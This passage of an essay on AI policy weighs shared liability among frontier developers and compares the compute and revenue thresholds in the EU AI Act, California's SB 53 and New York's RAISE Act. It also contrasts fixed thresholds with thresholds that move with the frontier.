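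Unequal shares are fairer, but Friedman's three inputs mostly measure size, so they would undercharge a small company that publishes a dangerous model's weights. A better formula would include safeguards, security and whether the weights are public. There is still a case for charging every follower something, because even a follower that builds nothing dangerous can push the leader to hurry. Equal payment would keep small firms out, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer competitors can mean less danger. That is an argument for limiting entry openly, but it does not show that the small firms caused a quarter or a third of the harm.

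The arrangement would also give the leader power over its competitors. If a careless follower caused a disaster, the leader would probably owe the largest share of the excess, so it would have reason to demand audits, but it might demand them mainly from rivals it wanted to get rid of. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, but someone independent would need to check that the companies used the exemption for safety. Companies beyond the reach of American courts would pay nothing.

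Shared liability helps most with disasters that are too large for one company but small enough for the industry to survive. It doesn't further deter companies from risking extinction, since every company would already lose everything.

### Which developers the laws cover

The main AI safety laws require certain developers to write down their precautions, follow them and report serious incidents. They fine developers who don't comply, but they don't charge for the risk itself. To decide which developers are dangerous enough to regulate, legislators have mostly used the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model.

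| Law | Training compute | Company revenue | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No threshold | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over $500 million a year for the fullest duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents |
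| New York's RAISE Act, after amendment | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over $500 million a year | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

The European threshold is ten times lower than the American ones, so it also covers developers further behind the frontier. Models above it are presumed to be risky, but a developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally risky. California requires somewhat less of a company that trains a model above its threshold but earns under $500 million.

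A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to identify companies that can afford a compliance department, but a poor way to identify dangerous ones. A well-funded lab with no product could secretly have the world's most advanced AI and still fall below the threshold. The New York legislature's first version of its bill, from June 2025, used spending on compute instead. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, a clause aimed at followers who train on a leader's outputs.

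The penalties are far too small to reflect the price of the risk. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and the charge in the example above was 8 million times that. These fines can make a company file its reports, but no company would give up a profitable model to avoid one.

A fixed compute threshold treats leaders and followers differently only for a while. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, a follower training with 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about 20 months. It would then have the duties that lawmakers wrote for frontier developers, though the leader might be as far ahead as before.

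Better methods have the opposite effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now will take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. A follower could then build it without meeting the American thresholds, and it would only just meet the European one. Friedman makes the same criticism of limits based on parameter count. Fixed thresholds therefore eventually cover some large models that are no longer remarkable while missing some small ones that are still dangerous.

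A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Suppose a law covered any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If the leader used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a follower at 10<sup>25</sup> would be exempt. If both grew at the same rate, the follower would always stay exempt, even when its models had far surpassed today's best. That suits step hazard, but it is a bad rule for misuse, because a follower's model can be capable enough to cause harm even if it is far behind the leader's.

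A moving line also requires the government to know how capable the most advanced models are, including unreleased ones. And if the leading lab paused to test its system, its followers could cross the line by catching up and take on new duties. That may be welcome, since followers who get close to a paused leader are the ones most likely to make it resume.

A sensible law would use both kinds of threshold, imposing permanent duties at a fixed level of dangerous ability, measured by tests rather than compute, and extra duties on whoever is at or near the frontier. Existing laws can change, but slowly. The Commission can revise the European figure, and from 2027 a California department must recommend updates each year, though the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

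Governments can also act against particular models without any threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. Experts it surveyed just before the order gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order doesn't count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.
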